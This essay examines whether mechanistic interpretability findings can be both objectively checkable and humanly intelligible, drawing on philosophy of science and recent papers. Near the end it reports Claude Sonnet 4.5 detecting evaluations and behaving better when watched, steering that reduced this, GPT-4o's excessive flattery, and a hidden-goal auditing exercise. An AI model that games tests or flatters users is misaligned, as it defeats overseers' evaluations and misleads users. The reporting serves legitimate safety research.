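# Whether Findings About the Insides of AI Models Can Be Both Objectively Checkable and Humanly Intelligible

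## What it means for an explanation to be checkable and to be intelligible

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain how the internal parts of a trained neural network cause its behaviour. Neural networks are the programs inside today's language models, image classifiers and game-playing systems. Engineers design the training process that produces a network, but nobody writes the rules it follows, and in almost all cases the engineers do not know how it arrives at its answers. Researchers who study a network's insides are expected to report findings that other people can check without relying on the researchers' judgement, and that a person can understand. Philosophers of science argued over both demands long before anyone applied them to neural networks.

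Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a broad review of the field, mention image classifiers that identify a fish by the fingers of the angler holding it. Suppose a researcher examines such a classifier and reports that one internal unit, number 87, becomes active when a photograph shows human fingers, and that this activity makes the classifier more likely to answer "fish". The report is easy to understand, and it is slightly funny, which helps people remember it and probably believe it. Whether it is true is less clear, because unit 87 might respond to skin or to any row of pale stripes, and the classifier might recognise fish just as well without it.

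Now suppose the researcher publishes the complete list of the several million numbers that make up the classifier. The list is as accurate as an account can be, and anyone can check it by running the classifier, but nobody learns anything about fish from it.

### The parts of a network

A network turns an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetical steps, usually arranged in layers. An activation is a number, or list of numbers, that the network computes at some internal point while processing an input. A neuron is a single internal unit whose output is one activation. In the commonest design, a neuron multiplies each number $x_i$ that it receives from the layer before by a weight $w_i$, adds up the products and a constant $b$, and passes the total through a simple function $\sigma$ (one popular choice turns negative numbers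 into zero and leaves the rest alone):

$$a = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs are correct often enough. The weights then stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input.

Neurons and weights can be identified directly, but features and circuits are closer to hypotheses. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of fingers, that some part or direction inside the network supposedly represents. A direction is a particular weighted combination of many activations. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that supposedly carries out one task. Many neurons don't stand for a single feature because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. For this reason, Sharkey and colleagues treat the choice of parts as a separate research problem.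 In their scheme, a researcher breaks the network into components, proposes what each one does, tests the proposal, and returns to an earlier step if the test fails.

The commonest test is ablation, which means switching off or replacing an internal part to see what changes in the output. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's score for "fish" on photograph $x$, and let $f(x;\,a=c)$ be the score when the experimenter holds the neuron's activation at the value $c$. The effect of the ablation on that photograph is

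$$f(x) - f(x;\,a=c).$$

The experimenter has to choose $c$. It could be zero or the neuron's average over many photographs, for example, and these choices can give different results. If a neuron's value is usually close to 2, setting it to 0 puts the network into a state it never enters in ordinary use. Some of the change in the output may then come from that unusual state rather than from the loss of the neuron's information.

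### What counts as a check

People who call a finding objective may mean that it agrees with the facts, that it does not depend on the observer's judgement, or that it has survived other people's criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Scientific Objectivity* treats these as separate conceptions of objectivity, each with its own problems.

An explanation should ultimately agree with the facts, but we can check the facts only through evidence, and the same evidence can fit more than one explanation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a suspect's fingerprints on the murder weapon fit with his guilt, but also with his having used it as a kitchen knife. The report on unit 87 is a clear case of this problem. Any photograph in which the unit responds to fingers also shows skin, so even a thousand such photographs fit both explanations.

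Independence from the observer is easier to achieve. The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison gave the name "mechanical objectivity" to an ideal of scientific illustration in which fixed routines of reproduction replace the illustrator's discretion. The philosopher of science Heather Douglas describes a similar idea, procedural objectivity, in which a procedure gives the same outcome no matter who carries it out, as when different people mark the same multiple-choice test. But Douglas (2004) warns in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity* that somebody still chose the questions, the thresholds and the kinds of evidence that count, so the procedure moves human judgement to an earlier stage rather than removing it.

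The history of the thermometer shows the limits of such a procedure. Mercury, air and water thermometers disagree between the freezing and boiling points of water, and early investigators had no thermometer known to be correct to test them against. According to the philosopher Hasok Chang, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises, they chose air thermometers because these agreed with one another more closely than thermometers of the other types did. That gave them a reliable instrument but did not guarantee that it tracked the real temperature. Similarly, every laboratory can obtain the same numerical score for an explanation of a neural network, and the score may still measure the wrong thing.

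The philosopher Helen Longino treats objectivity as a feature of communities. She considers a method of inquiry objective to the degree that criticism can change its results, and she sets four conditions: critics need recognised places to publish, they and the people they criticise need shared standards, criticism has to change what people do, and qualified practitioners must have equal intellectual authority. Douglas distinguishes this kind of objectivity from simple agreement among observers. Suppose ten people look at the photographs that most strongly activate unit 87 and all write down "fingers". If they all saw the same photographs and share the same habits of thought, their agreement counts for little, and an argument between them would count for more. Even an argument can leave a shared bias in place if the participants are too alike.

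Douglas counts eight senses of objectivity and argues that none reduces to the others. Two more matter here because they come closest to testing a result against the facts. A result has manipulable objectivity when people can use it as a tool to intervene reliably in the world. In an example Douglas borrows from Ian Hacking, scientists do not doubt that electrons exist when they use them in a microscope to make images of other things. A result has convergent objectivity when several independent routes lead to it.

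If a second team replicates a finding by running the same code on the same network, this shows that the finding does not depend on who runs the code, but little else, because any mistakes in the code will recur. If the second team reaches the same finding by a different method, that is stronger evidence that the finding agrees with the facts, provided the methods do not share a hidden source of error.

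An ablation is a more direct test, because the experimenter changes the network and observes the result. If holding unit 87 at its average makes the classifier stop recognising fish in anglers' hands, the unit matters for those photographs, whatever anyone thinks of the explanation. But the experiment doesn't show that "fingers" is the right description of the unit, because a unit that responded to skin would pass the same test.

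A proof depends least on the observer, since every competent checker, human or machine, should reach the same verdict. It can also agree unusually closely with the facts when its subject is a trained network. The network is itself a mathematical object whose weights are all recorded, so a theorem about those weights is directly about the network, apart from rounding errors, whereas a physicist's theorem is about an idealised model of a planet or a gas. But a proof establishes only the statement proved. A compact proof, for example, bounds a network's accuracy in fewer steps than checking every input, but it does not establish every claim in the English explanation that accompanies it.

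None of these tests guarantees that an explanation will survive criticism. Someone still has to ask whether the average was a sensible value for the ablation, or whether the theorem was the right one to prove. Critics can only ask such questions about an explanation they can follow, so checking depends partly on intelligibility.

### Whether understanding is part of explanation

Carl Hempel's account of explanation, which set the terms of the twentieth-century debate, seems at first to leave no room for intelligibility. For Hempel, an explanation is an argument with true, testable premises, at least one of which is a general law, and the event to be explained follows from them with certainty or high probability. Hu (2021), in *Hempel on scientific understanding*, gives a simple example: a baby has Down's syndrome because her cells have three copies of chromosome 21, and any infant whose cells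 have three copies has Down's syndrome. The quality of this argument, like the validity of a mathematical proof, does not depend on who reads it, although whether a reader understands it depends greatly on the reader. On the usual reading of Hempel, understanding is therefore psychological and not part of what makes an explanation good. By that standard, a ten-million-step derivation of a classifier's output from its weights would seem to be a very good explanation, even if no one could understand it.

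Hu collects passages that show the usual reading of Hempel is too simple. In them, Hempel wrote that scientific explanation aims at understanding, by which he meant the insight that an event is an instance of a general pattern. He dismissed the feeling of familiarity. This aim seems inconsistent with his view that explanations are good or bad independently of readers, since understanding varies from reader to reader. Hu resolves this by imagining ideal scientists, who can tell whether each premise is true, see whether the conclusion follows, and apply the laws to other cases. Ideal scientists all understand the same things, so an explanation is objectively good if it would give them understanding. Hu concedes that Hempel never made this argument. It restores consistency but helps little with neural networks, because an ideal scientist can follow a derivation of ten million steps and no actual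 scientist can.

*The Epistemic Value of Understanding* (de Regt 2009) argues, against both Hempel and J. D. Trout, that the pragmatic side of explanation, which depends on the people who use it, is crucial for achieving science's epistemic aims. De Regt analyses this side as intelligibility. The argument has considerable merit, because scientists have to judge which law bears on which case and what they can safely neglect. A physicist who pictures a gas as a swarm of flying particles can tell, before calculating anything, that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, while a physicist who has the same equations but lacks that picture may not know where to start.

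Whether a theory is intelligible in this sense depends on context and can change over time, as *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003) argues. An explanation of a network in terms of rotations and frequencies may baffle a biologist but be obvious to an engineer who works with radio signals. So the demand for a "humanly intelligible" explanation is incomplete unless it specifies which people should be able to understand the explanation and what training they have.

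Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, objects that people are bad judges of their own understanding. Scientists and laypeople both treat the satisfying feeling an explanation gives them as a sign that it is correct, but the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. Trout traces it partly to two well-documented biases, overconfidence and hindsight (the tendency to see an outcome as having been predictable once one knows it). The feeling also harms inquiry, because people tend to stop investigating once they have it. C. S. Peirce compared a good explanation to a key turning in a lock, and Trout remarks that the alchemists surely felt the key turn too. Darwin found natural selection deeply satisfying as an explanation and was right. His satisfaction was trustworthy because the theory was true, but it could not have established that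 the theory was true.

*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) draws on experiments by the psychologist Frank Keil and co-authors suggesting that ordinary people routinely overestimate how deeply they understand things. It argues that scientists may be subject to the same illusion.

Trout's evidence casts doubt on the sense of understanding, the feeling of having grasped something. It casts much less doubt on intelligibility as an ability, meaning that a person can grasp an explanation and use it to predict or reason about new cases. Others can test this ability by giving someone the explanation and a set of new photographs and counting the correct predictions, whereas a person can only report the feeling. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network in roughly this way, as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical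 goals with it. Under that definition, outsiders can check intelligibility too. In practice, a researcher who writes that a result "makes sense" has usually reported the feeling without testing the ability.

### Useful falsehoods

Hempel required the premises of an explanation to be true. A lot of respectable science would fail that requirement because it uses idealisations, which are deliberate falsehoods or omissions that make an explanation easier to grasp. Physicists, for example, treat planets as points and surfaces as frictionless. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding can rest on such falsehoods or must rest on truths alone.

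Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik are two of the best-known defenders of idealisation. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, find that writers in this literature disagree about what idealisations are but agree that they are valuable for the access they give to features that would otherwise be hard or impossible to make out, rather than for their accuracy. Elgin's term is "true enough", and whether a representation is true enough depends on the larger argument or theory that uses it.

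Researchers often idealise when they explain networks. A researcher who labels a neuron "fingers" may be ignoring its weak response to sausages, and one who presents a circuit of twenty parts may have left out two hundred others that each make a small difference. Such omissions are idealisations rather than errors if the researcher knows what is being left out. In a network, the researcher can also measure how much the omissions matter, by ablating everything outside the circuit and checking how much of the original performance remains. The researcher can then report the explanation's degree of faithfulness, meaning how closely it matches what the network actually computes. Without that measurement, readers can't tell whether the explanation is a useful simplification or simply false.

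Oh and Jin mainly criticize the further step of treating an explanation of a network as a discovery about the phenomenon the network predicts. Scientists train a network $h^*$ to predict a phenomenon $f$, then extract an explanation $g^*$ of how the network does it. Reliability compares the predictions of $h^*$ with the outcomes of $f$, and faithfulness compares $g^*$ with $h^*$. Neither compares how $h^*$ works with how $f$ works, so they argue that no improvement in either can justify a claim about the phenomenon's mechanism.

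DeGrave and two co-authors trained networks to detect a viral respiratory infection from real chest X-rays, and the networks predicted well on images held back from training. Maps of the regions that influenced the output highlighted, among other things, the markers that radiographers place on an image to show left and right. When the researchers swapped the markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's images, the output shifted much more than when they swapped randomly chosen patches of the same size. The explanation was therefore faithful, because the networks did use the markers. The markers helped them predict infection because the positive and negative images came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

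New data exposed that shortcut. Oh and Jin then ask what would happen with a shortcut that holds in every population available for testing, and suggest the patient's position on the table as a possible example. A network that reads position and a network that reads disease would make identical predictions on all those images, so nobody could distinguish them by those predictions. Testing them on a sick patient positioned like a healthy one would reveal the difference, but someone would have to know enough about the disease to arrange that test deliberately. Even a network that matched the phenomenon on every possible input could do so through a different mechanism. Oh and Jin make only the modest claim that a faithful explanation of a reliable network can suggest a hypothesis about the world, if outside theory or experiment supports it.

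Oh and Jin accept that building the right causal structure into the network beforehand can work, but they point out that the knowledge then came from the designers, not from the network. They also apply the argument to circuits. In their view, scientists learn more about the network from circuits than from cruder methods, but no more about the world.

Most work in mechanistic interpretability avoids this trap because it studies the network itself. The last of the three cases still has a counterpart there, since an explanation can predict every output of a network while describing a mechanism the network does not use. But researchers are better placed than the radiologists because they can intervene on any internal part of the network, which is largely why ablation matters so much to them.

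### One property without the other

The clearest examples of checking without understanding come from mathematics. A proof assistant is a program that verifies a formally written proof one step at a time, whether or not anyone has followed the argument. If an AI system also found the proof, the theorem can be beyond reasonable doubt even though nobody can explain why it is true.

STOC, one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 because, according to its *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the area. Each submission now needs a video of about 20 to 30 minutes in which a listed author, visible on screen, presents the results and the ideas behind the proofs. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but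 not to give the talk. The written paper must contain every proof, and the video may not fill gaps in it. However, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

The committee asks for correctness and understanding separately, and a paper can fail on either. The video is better than no test of understanding, but it could be stronger. Reviewers can't interrupt a recording to ask a question, and a fluent speaker may leave them with the feeling of understanding that Trout distrusts.

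For the opposite case, Trout uses Galen, the second-century physician who attributed melancholy to black bile. A student can learn that explanation in a minute and use it to choose a treatment for a patient Galen never saw. The explanation is intelligible, but the mechanism it describes does not exist. Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy is a more uncomfortable example, because astronomers used it for centuries to predict the positions of the planets tolerably well. Predicting successfully with an explanation shows that a person grasps it, but not that it describes the actual mechanism. If unit 87 in fact responds to skin, a person who believes it responds to fingers will predict its response correctly for many photographs of anglers, but wrongly when an angler wears gloves.

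## The claim that trained networks contain explanations people can grasp

A researcher who looks for the mechanism behind unit 87 assumes that the mechanism exists and that a person could understand it if someone wrote it down. Few people in the field state either assumption, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) state both in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue for the first and present the second as a conjecture, without arguing for it.

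Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from generalisation, a network's ability to give good answers on inputs that its training did not include. They say that data have structure if a shorter description can generate them. For example, an equation and a starting position can reproduce a long table of readings from a swinging pendulum. The world has structure, training data inherit some of it, and a network that predicts new cases well has presumably learned some of it too. They conclude that the network's internal computations already explain its outputs. They call the idealised version of this explanation, stated in terms of the structures the network has learned, the network's "ur-explanation", and they want researchers to extract it rather than invent a story that happens to fit.

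In one sense the conclusion is hard to deny, because the internal computations of any computer program explain its outputs. The substantive claim is that someone could describe a network's computations in units larger than single weights. Generalisation is decent evidence for this, since a network that had only memorised its training photographs would do badly on new ones. It is weaker evidence that the description would be tidy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks memorise answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb.

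### Four conditions

On Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, an explanation belongs to mechanistic interpretability if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation is about the network alone. The software around a language model chooses words from the probabilities the network computes, and it may also run searches or call other models. An explanation that relies on the reasoning a chatbot wrote out before answering is about this larger system, so the definition excludes it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that the restriction reflects how the field happened to develop. People deal with whole systems, though, and even a perfect explanation of the network may leave out what the surrounding software contributes.

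An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist. If someone says a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen, the steps follow properly, but the explanation isn't ontic because there is no aether. Strictly applied, the condition also excludes the idealisations that Elgin defends, including the label "fingers" for a neuron that responds weakly to sausages.

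A causal-mechanistic explanation describes every step from cause to effect. Shark attacks predict high ice cream sales but do not cause them, so they do not explain the sales. "The heart exists to pump blood" gives a purpose, and "metals expand when heated" gives a law, but neither describes the intervening steps. The explanation of the metal becomes causal-mechanistic when we add that heated atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average distance between them.

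A falsifiable explanation yields predictions that could turn out wrong. If a researcher reports that unit 87 "contributes to the overall impression of the scene", no activation of the unit could be evidence against the report.

The four conditions make an explanation checkable, but none of them requires that a person be able to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe an explanation that every network has, which is a record of each intermediate number the network computes between an input $x$ and its output $y$. The record is a formal proof that $f(x) = y$. It concerns the network alone, it refers to real activations, it has no causal gaps, and one wrong number would refute it. It therefore seems to meet all four conditions, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider it a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

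### Matching the steps as well as the answers

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network. It has explanatory faithfulness over a set of inputs $D$ to the extent that the intermediate values $\mathbf{s}_i$ it predicts at each layer $i$ match the network's activations $\mathbf{x}_i$.

Suppose a network quadruples a number by doubling it twice, and someone explains that it triples the number and then adds the original. This explanation gets every output right, so no test of outputs can show that it is wrong. But for an input of 5, the explanation predicts 15 after the first step, while the network has 10.

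That is an improvement on comparing outputs, and anyone with access to the network can run the comparison, but it leaves some decisions to the researcher. "Closely" has no meaning until someone chooses a scale of precision, a point that Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob. Someone must also choose how to measure the error, since an explanation with a small average error may have an enormous error on one photograph in a thousand. And because an explanation in English doesn't predict any numbers, somebody has to decide which activations correspond to "there are fingers in the picture". A sufficiently flexible translation can make a bad explanation fit.

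Researchers cannot compare their explanation directly with the ur-explanation to check whether they have captured it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi address this problem with an argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of our best physical theories would be a miracle if those theories were nowhere near the truth. They first apply the argument to the network, whose successful predictions suggest that its internal representations correspond to something in the world. They then apply it to the researcher's explanation. If the explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions on those activations have the expected effects, it would be a strange coincidence if the explanation were badly wrong.

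Ptolemy's astronomy is the traditional counterexample to this argument, and interpretability has its own. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) begin with two teams that studied the same algorithmic task and produced apparently valid explanations of the same model. The proposed mechanisms were inconsistent, so at least one explanation looked successful but was false. A defender could reply that the tests were too lenient, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the significance levels researchers use in practice may be much too weak to establish that an explanation is faithful.

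### Explanatory Optimism

Let $C_M$ be the set of concepts that a machine uses and $C_H$ the set that people have. If $C_M$ lies inside $C_H$, people already have every concept they need. Otherwise the machine uses some concepts that people lack, which form the set $C_M \setminus C_H$. People could learn some of these with effort or a good teacher. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ones that people could never learn "alien concepts".

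Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that alien concepts matter little or not at all to a network's behaviour. In the strong version, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence "within some explanatory complexity class", and in the weak version they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave defining such a class to future work.

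They allow the human reader as much time as necessary, memory aids, and an explanation that somebody else found. They expect the explanation's length, though, to grow more slowly than the number of parameters, which are the weights and constants that training adjusts, and not to grow at all with the number of possible inputs. The second requirement sensibly excludes a table of every answer, but the first excludes very little. For a network with a trillion parameters, $N = 10^{12}$, an explanation of $\sqrt{N}$ characters would be a million characters long, or about two novels. But $N^{0.9}$ also grows more slowly than $N$, and an explanation of that length would have about 63 billion characters. Reading it at 1,500 characters a minute without stopping would take eighty years.

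It is hard to say what would refute the conjecture. It asserts that explanations exist, so a team that searches for ten years without finding one has not shown that there are none. An exhaustive search for the shortest explanation would not settle the matter either, because no program can compute the length of the shortest description of every file. And if someone built a network that nobody could explain, an optimist could say that it falls outside the relevant complexity class. The conjecture would therefore not yet pass the falsifiability test that Ayonrinde and Jaburi set for explanations of networks. They seem aware of this, and they ask complexity theorists and philosophers to formalise the conjecture.

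A more modest version of the claim can be tested now. Researchers could train a series of increasingly large networks on one task, give people the best available explanation of each, and measure how well those people predict the networks' behaviour on new inputs. If the length of explanation needed for a given score rose in proportion to the number of parameters, or if scores stayed at chance however long people studied, the prospects for making that kind of network understandable to people would look poor. This evidence would be provisional, since someone might later find a better explanation.

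Suppose that unit 87 responds to some property Q, rather than to fingers or skin, and that no person can describe Q but a second network can reliably detect it. Researchers could still measure how much Q matters by ablating the unit, prove a bound on how often the classifier fails when Q is absent, or build a detector for Q. But nobody could predict whether a photograph of a glove puppet would trigger the detector. A concept like Q would therefore make findings about the unit unintelligible to people, though researchers could still check many of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that the field would face insurmountable obstacles if even the weak principle were false. This is true if the aim is to explain networks to people, but less true if the aim is to build a good detector.

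If Q is unfamiliar rather than alien, there is much more reason for optimism. Some researchers expect large networks to converge on a shared set of concepts, which would help if they resembled ours. Optimism doesn't depend on this convergence, however, because it requires only that people can learn the concepts with the right explanation.

### Which virtues help whom

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose comparing competing explanations by their "explanatory virtues", meaning properties that reliably indicate truth. They draw these virtues from several traditions in the philosophy of science and give formulas for most of them, hoping that different researchers will compute the same scores. Although they justify every virtue by its connection with truth, some virtues make an explanation easier to test and others make it easier to grasp.

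In the formulas, $E$ is the explanation, $\mathbf{x}_T$ is the data available when someone devised it, $\mathbf{x}_I$ is later data, and $B$ is the background theory the explanation assumes.

| Virtue | Meaning | Demand it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Probability that the explanation gives to the known data, $P(\mathbf{x}_T \mid E)$ | Checkable |
| Fruitfulness | Probability that it gives to new data, $P(\mathbf{x}_I \mid E)$ | Checkable, and intelligible if a person makes the predictions |
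| Precision | How narrowly it restricts what the data could be | Checkable |
| Falsifiability | Whether it makes testable predictions | Checkable |
| Consistency | Freedom from contradiction | Both |
| Co-explanation and unification | How far it connects observations with one another | Both |
| Parsimony | Number of entities it assumes | Intelligible |
| Conciseness | Its length in bits, given $B$ | Intelligible |
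| Complexity | Length of the shortest program that generates it | Neither, reliably |
| Hard-to-varyness | Whether small changes to it would make it worse | Checkable |
| Nomologicity | Whether it appeals to general laws | Both |

Co-explanation is the least familiar of these. Suppose two neurons are each active half the time. According to one explanation they are independent, so both should be active on a quarter of inputs. According to another, both copy a single earlier signal, so both should be active on half. The explanations do equally well on each neuron separately. When an input does activate both, the copying explanation gains

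$$\log_2\frac{1/2}{1/2 \times 1/2} = 1 \text{ bit}$$

for connecting them. It also gives the reader one thing to remember instead of two.

Conciseness depends on $B$, which varies from reader to reader, as intelligibility does for de Regt and Dieks, so it is not the objective count it appears to be. Complexity depends less on the reader, but the shortest program that generates an explanation may be as unreadable as a compressed file, and nobody can be sure they have found it.

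An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise the value of

$$hv(E) = \log P(\mathbf{x}_T \mid E) - k(E),$$

where $k$ measures complexity. If adding "or sausages" to the description of unit 87 costs 12 bits of complexity and improves the fit by 40, the original description was easy to vary and the researcher should make the change. An exception that costs 12 bits and gains 3 is an excuse. The formula trades fit against complexity at one bit for one bit, which is a natural rate for a machine that compresses files. A human reader might gladly give up 40 bits of accuracy to avoid one more exception.

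Ayonrinde and Jaburi applied their list of explanatory virtues to four families of methods and report that current work often neglects simplicity, unification, co-explanation and general principles. Most of these virtues make an explanation easier to grasp. Researchers have put more effort into measuring whether explanations fit than whether anyone could use them.

### Terabytes and paragraphs

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary, makes the best-known argument that large models have no explanations people can grasp. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in short-term memory takes up less than a kilobyte, or roughly a paragraph. Getting from the weights to such an explanation means compressing them by a factor of at least a billion. If that were possible, according to the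 commentary, engineers might be able to greatly simplify the model itself, and such a large one might never have been needed.

The starting figure overstates how much there is to explain, because a file's size is an upper limit on the information in it and many of a large network's weights may be redundant. AI Frontiers notes, in a different context, that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which is some evidence of redundancy.

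Requiring an explanation to fit in one paragraph is too strict. Nobody holds human physiology in short-term memory. Doctors learn it over years, from books that run to many megabytes, and work with a small part of it at a time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow the reader the same help. A short explanation also relies on what its readers already know. "The unit responds to fingers" is brief because the reader can already recognise fingers, an ability that would take a great many bits to describe in terms of pixels. Geoffrey Hinton said in a 2018 interview that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago. That seems right about rules that start from pixels, but it doesn't rule out a simple rule that combines features the network has already learned to detect.

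A large model can also have a short explanation. A telephone directory needs all its pages, but one sentence explains how it works: the names are in alphabetical order, and each has a number beside it. Similarly, a language model that stores millions of facts might use a mechanism that researchers could describe briefly without including the facts.

The argument also treats an explanation of a network as a summary of all its weights, but most questions are narrower. To explain why the classifier labeled one photograph a fish, a researcher can ablate everything outside a small circuit and ignore the rest if the label stays the same.

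Explaining one behaviour of a network may require examining many more of its weights than the finished explanation mentions, though it doesn't require summarising all of them. AI Frontiers cites a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months on a single task performed by Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They found a group of components that seemed to be involved, but these did worse when the format of the task changed slightly, so other parts of the network were presumably involved too. When researchers disable a component, later parts of the network may also partly compensate for it, making it look unimportant.

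The argument holds up best for rare cases. Much of a model's size presumably goes to handling inputs for which no simple rule works, and compression discards these first. Accidents also tend to happen on these inputs. If an explanation correctly predicts a model's behaviour on 99.9% of inputs, and the model receives ten million a day, the explanation fails ten thousand times a day. A researcher can catch these failures as they occur by running the explanation alongside the network and flagging each input on which they disagree, but this doesn't reveal how the model will behave on a rare input that nobody has tried.

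*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) responds to the claim that faithful explanations must grow too complex to use. Christopher Potts, a researcher at Stanford, argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to understand. The comparison supports optimism about checking explanations, since researchers can intervene on a network more precisely than any biologist can on a mouse. But a deterministic system can still be hard to understand, as a list of ten million arithmetical steps would be. Potts accepts that current approaches may fail and treats the sceptics' argument as a reason to look for better ones. His optimism is selective. In October 2026, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), he dismissed a colleague's long essay on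 the legibility of neurons as little more than a hunch, while Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the understood share of leading models' workings below 0.01%.

AI Frontiers and Potts also disagree about interpretability's track record. According to AI Frontiers, the returns have been roughly nonexistent. One of its examples is the saliency map, a picture that highlights the regions of an image supposedly responsible for a decision. The maps looked convincing, but some barely changed when experimenters set layers of the network to random values. Potts lists cases in which studying networks led to better ones, including a 2013 image classifier that Zeiler and Fergus improved by examining what its parts responded to. On safety, he concedes most of the sceptics' point. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively flattering, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it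 by changing its training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, analysis of its internal mechanisms played no part.

### The whole system and its parts

A narrow explanation is enough for a narrow question, but some people want to know whether a model will ever deceive its users, which depends on everything the model might do. In their 2024 article *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argue that explaining an AI system piece by piece fails to show how it works as a whole, and that safety requires this wider understanding. They recommend the coordinated strategies that life scientists use to work out the functional organisation of an organism.

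That is a reasonable answer to the size argument, because a network's functional organisation can be described much more briefly than the whole network. A student can learn how the heart, lungs and blood vessels work together without learning about every cell, but won't be able to predict a rare disease that begins in a few unusual cells. Likewise, the wider understanding that Kästner and Crook describe makes the whole network more intelligible, but it can't by itself support a guarantee about every input.

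It also requires someone to decide how to divide the network into parts. An anatomist can cut around a heart, but nothing in a list of weights marks where one functional part ends and the next begins. Iwan Williams and colleagues discuss this problem in the 2025 position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, where they argue that the field relies on concepts and assumptions that deserve more examination.

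Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of sparse autoencoders, which are networks that researchers train to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. Anyone who uses this method assumes that only a few features are active at once and that they combine by addition, even though the method can appear to find the features without human help. Some popular versions add the assumption that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important. If a network doesn't fit these assumptions, the method will still produce a list of features, many of which may have sensible-looking names.

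This weakens the ontic condition. The condition requires the parts in an explanation to be real, but the researcher's method influences which parts can be found. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that all explanations depend on prior theory in this way. The practical remedy is to state the assumptions and check whether methods with different assumptions find the same parts.

### Findings that only have to be useful

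In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped pursuing complete explanations of networks. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives disappointing progress as one reason. Self-repair confounds ablation results, and sparse autoencoders leave an error that shows no sign of disappearing. The team doesn't rule out that complete explanations could be achieved, but it now prefers to judge research by "proxy tasks", measurable tasks that stand in for a larger goal in AI safety.

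Its leading example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for harmful behaviour, the rate had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at detecting tests, and it behaved best when it detected one. Anthropic's researchers recorded the activations $h$ produced by a prompt that described a test and by a prompt that described a real user, and took the difference:

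$$v = h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{real}}.$$

They then subtracted this direction from the model's activations while it took the tests again, and the rate rose to about 8%. The method worked even though nobody knew in any detail how the model detected tests. More elaborate directions from sparse autoencoders did no better.

Approximation error was a poor guide for DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders because nobody could say how much a slightly lower error mattered. Testing on tasks gave clearer results. The team had expected classifiers built on a few interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda (2025) said that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of, but do worse than much simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they are looking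 for. He wants findings to be both true and useful, and thinks objective tasks help researchers avoid fooling themselves about either.

This position relaxes the demand for intelligibility. A researcher can subtract $v$ without being able to explain the mechanism to anyone, and other people can repeat the procedure and get the same rate. In Douglas's terms, the finding has manipulable objectivity, which means it works as a tool. Its success as a tool confirms only that subtracting $v$ changes the model's behaviour, not that $v$ stands for "this is a test" and nothing else. Some of the 8% could be a side effect of pushing the network into an unusual state, a problem Google DeepMind describes as a core difficulty of such work.

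Critics think the field will lose more than it expects. One reader, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, wrote that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, and would have fared badly if they had considered only plans that would produce results within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that task scores gradually replace understanding as the goal, because only research that beats a simpler method survives. DeepMind's team has a partial answer, because a task can measure understanding directly. In one exercise, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others who did not know the goal tried to discover it. Anyone can check whether the second group identified the goal correctly, and they can hardly do so without understanding something about the model.

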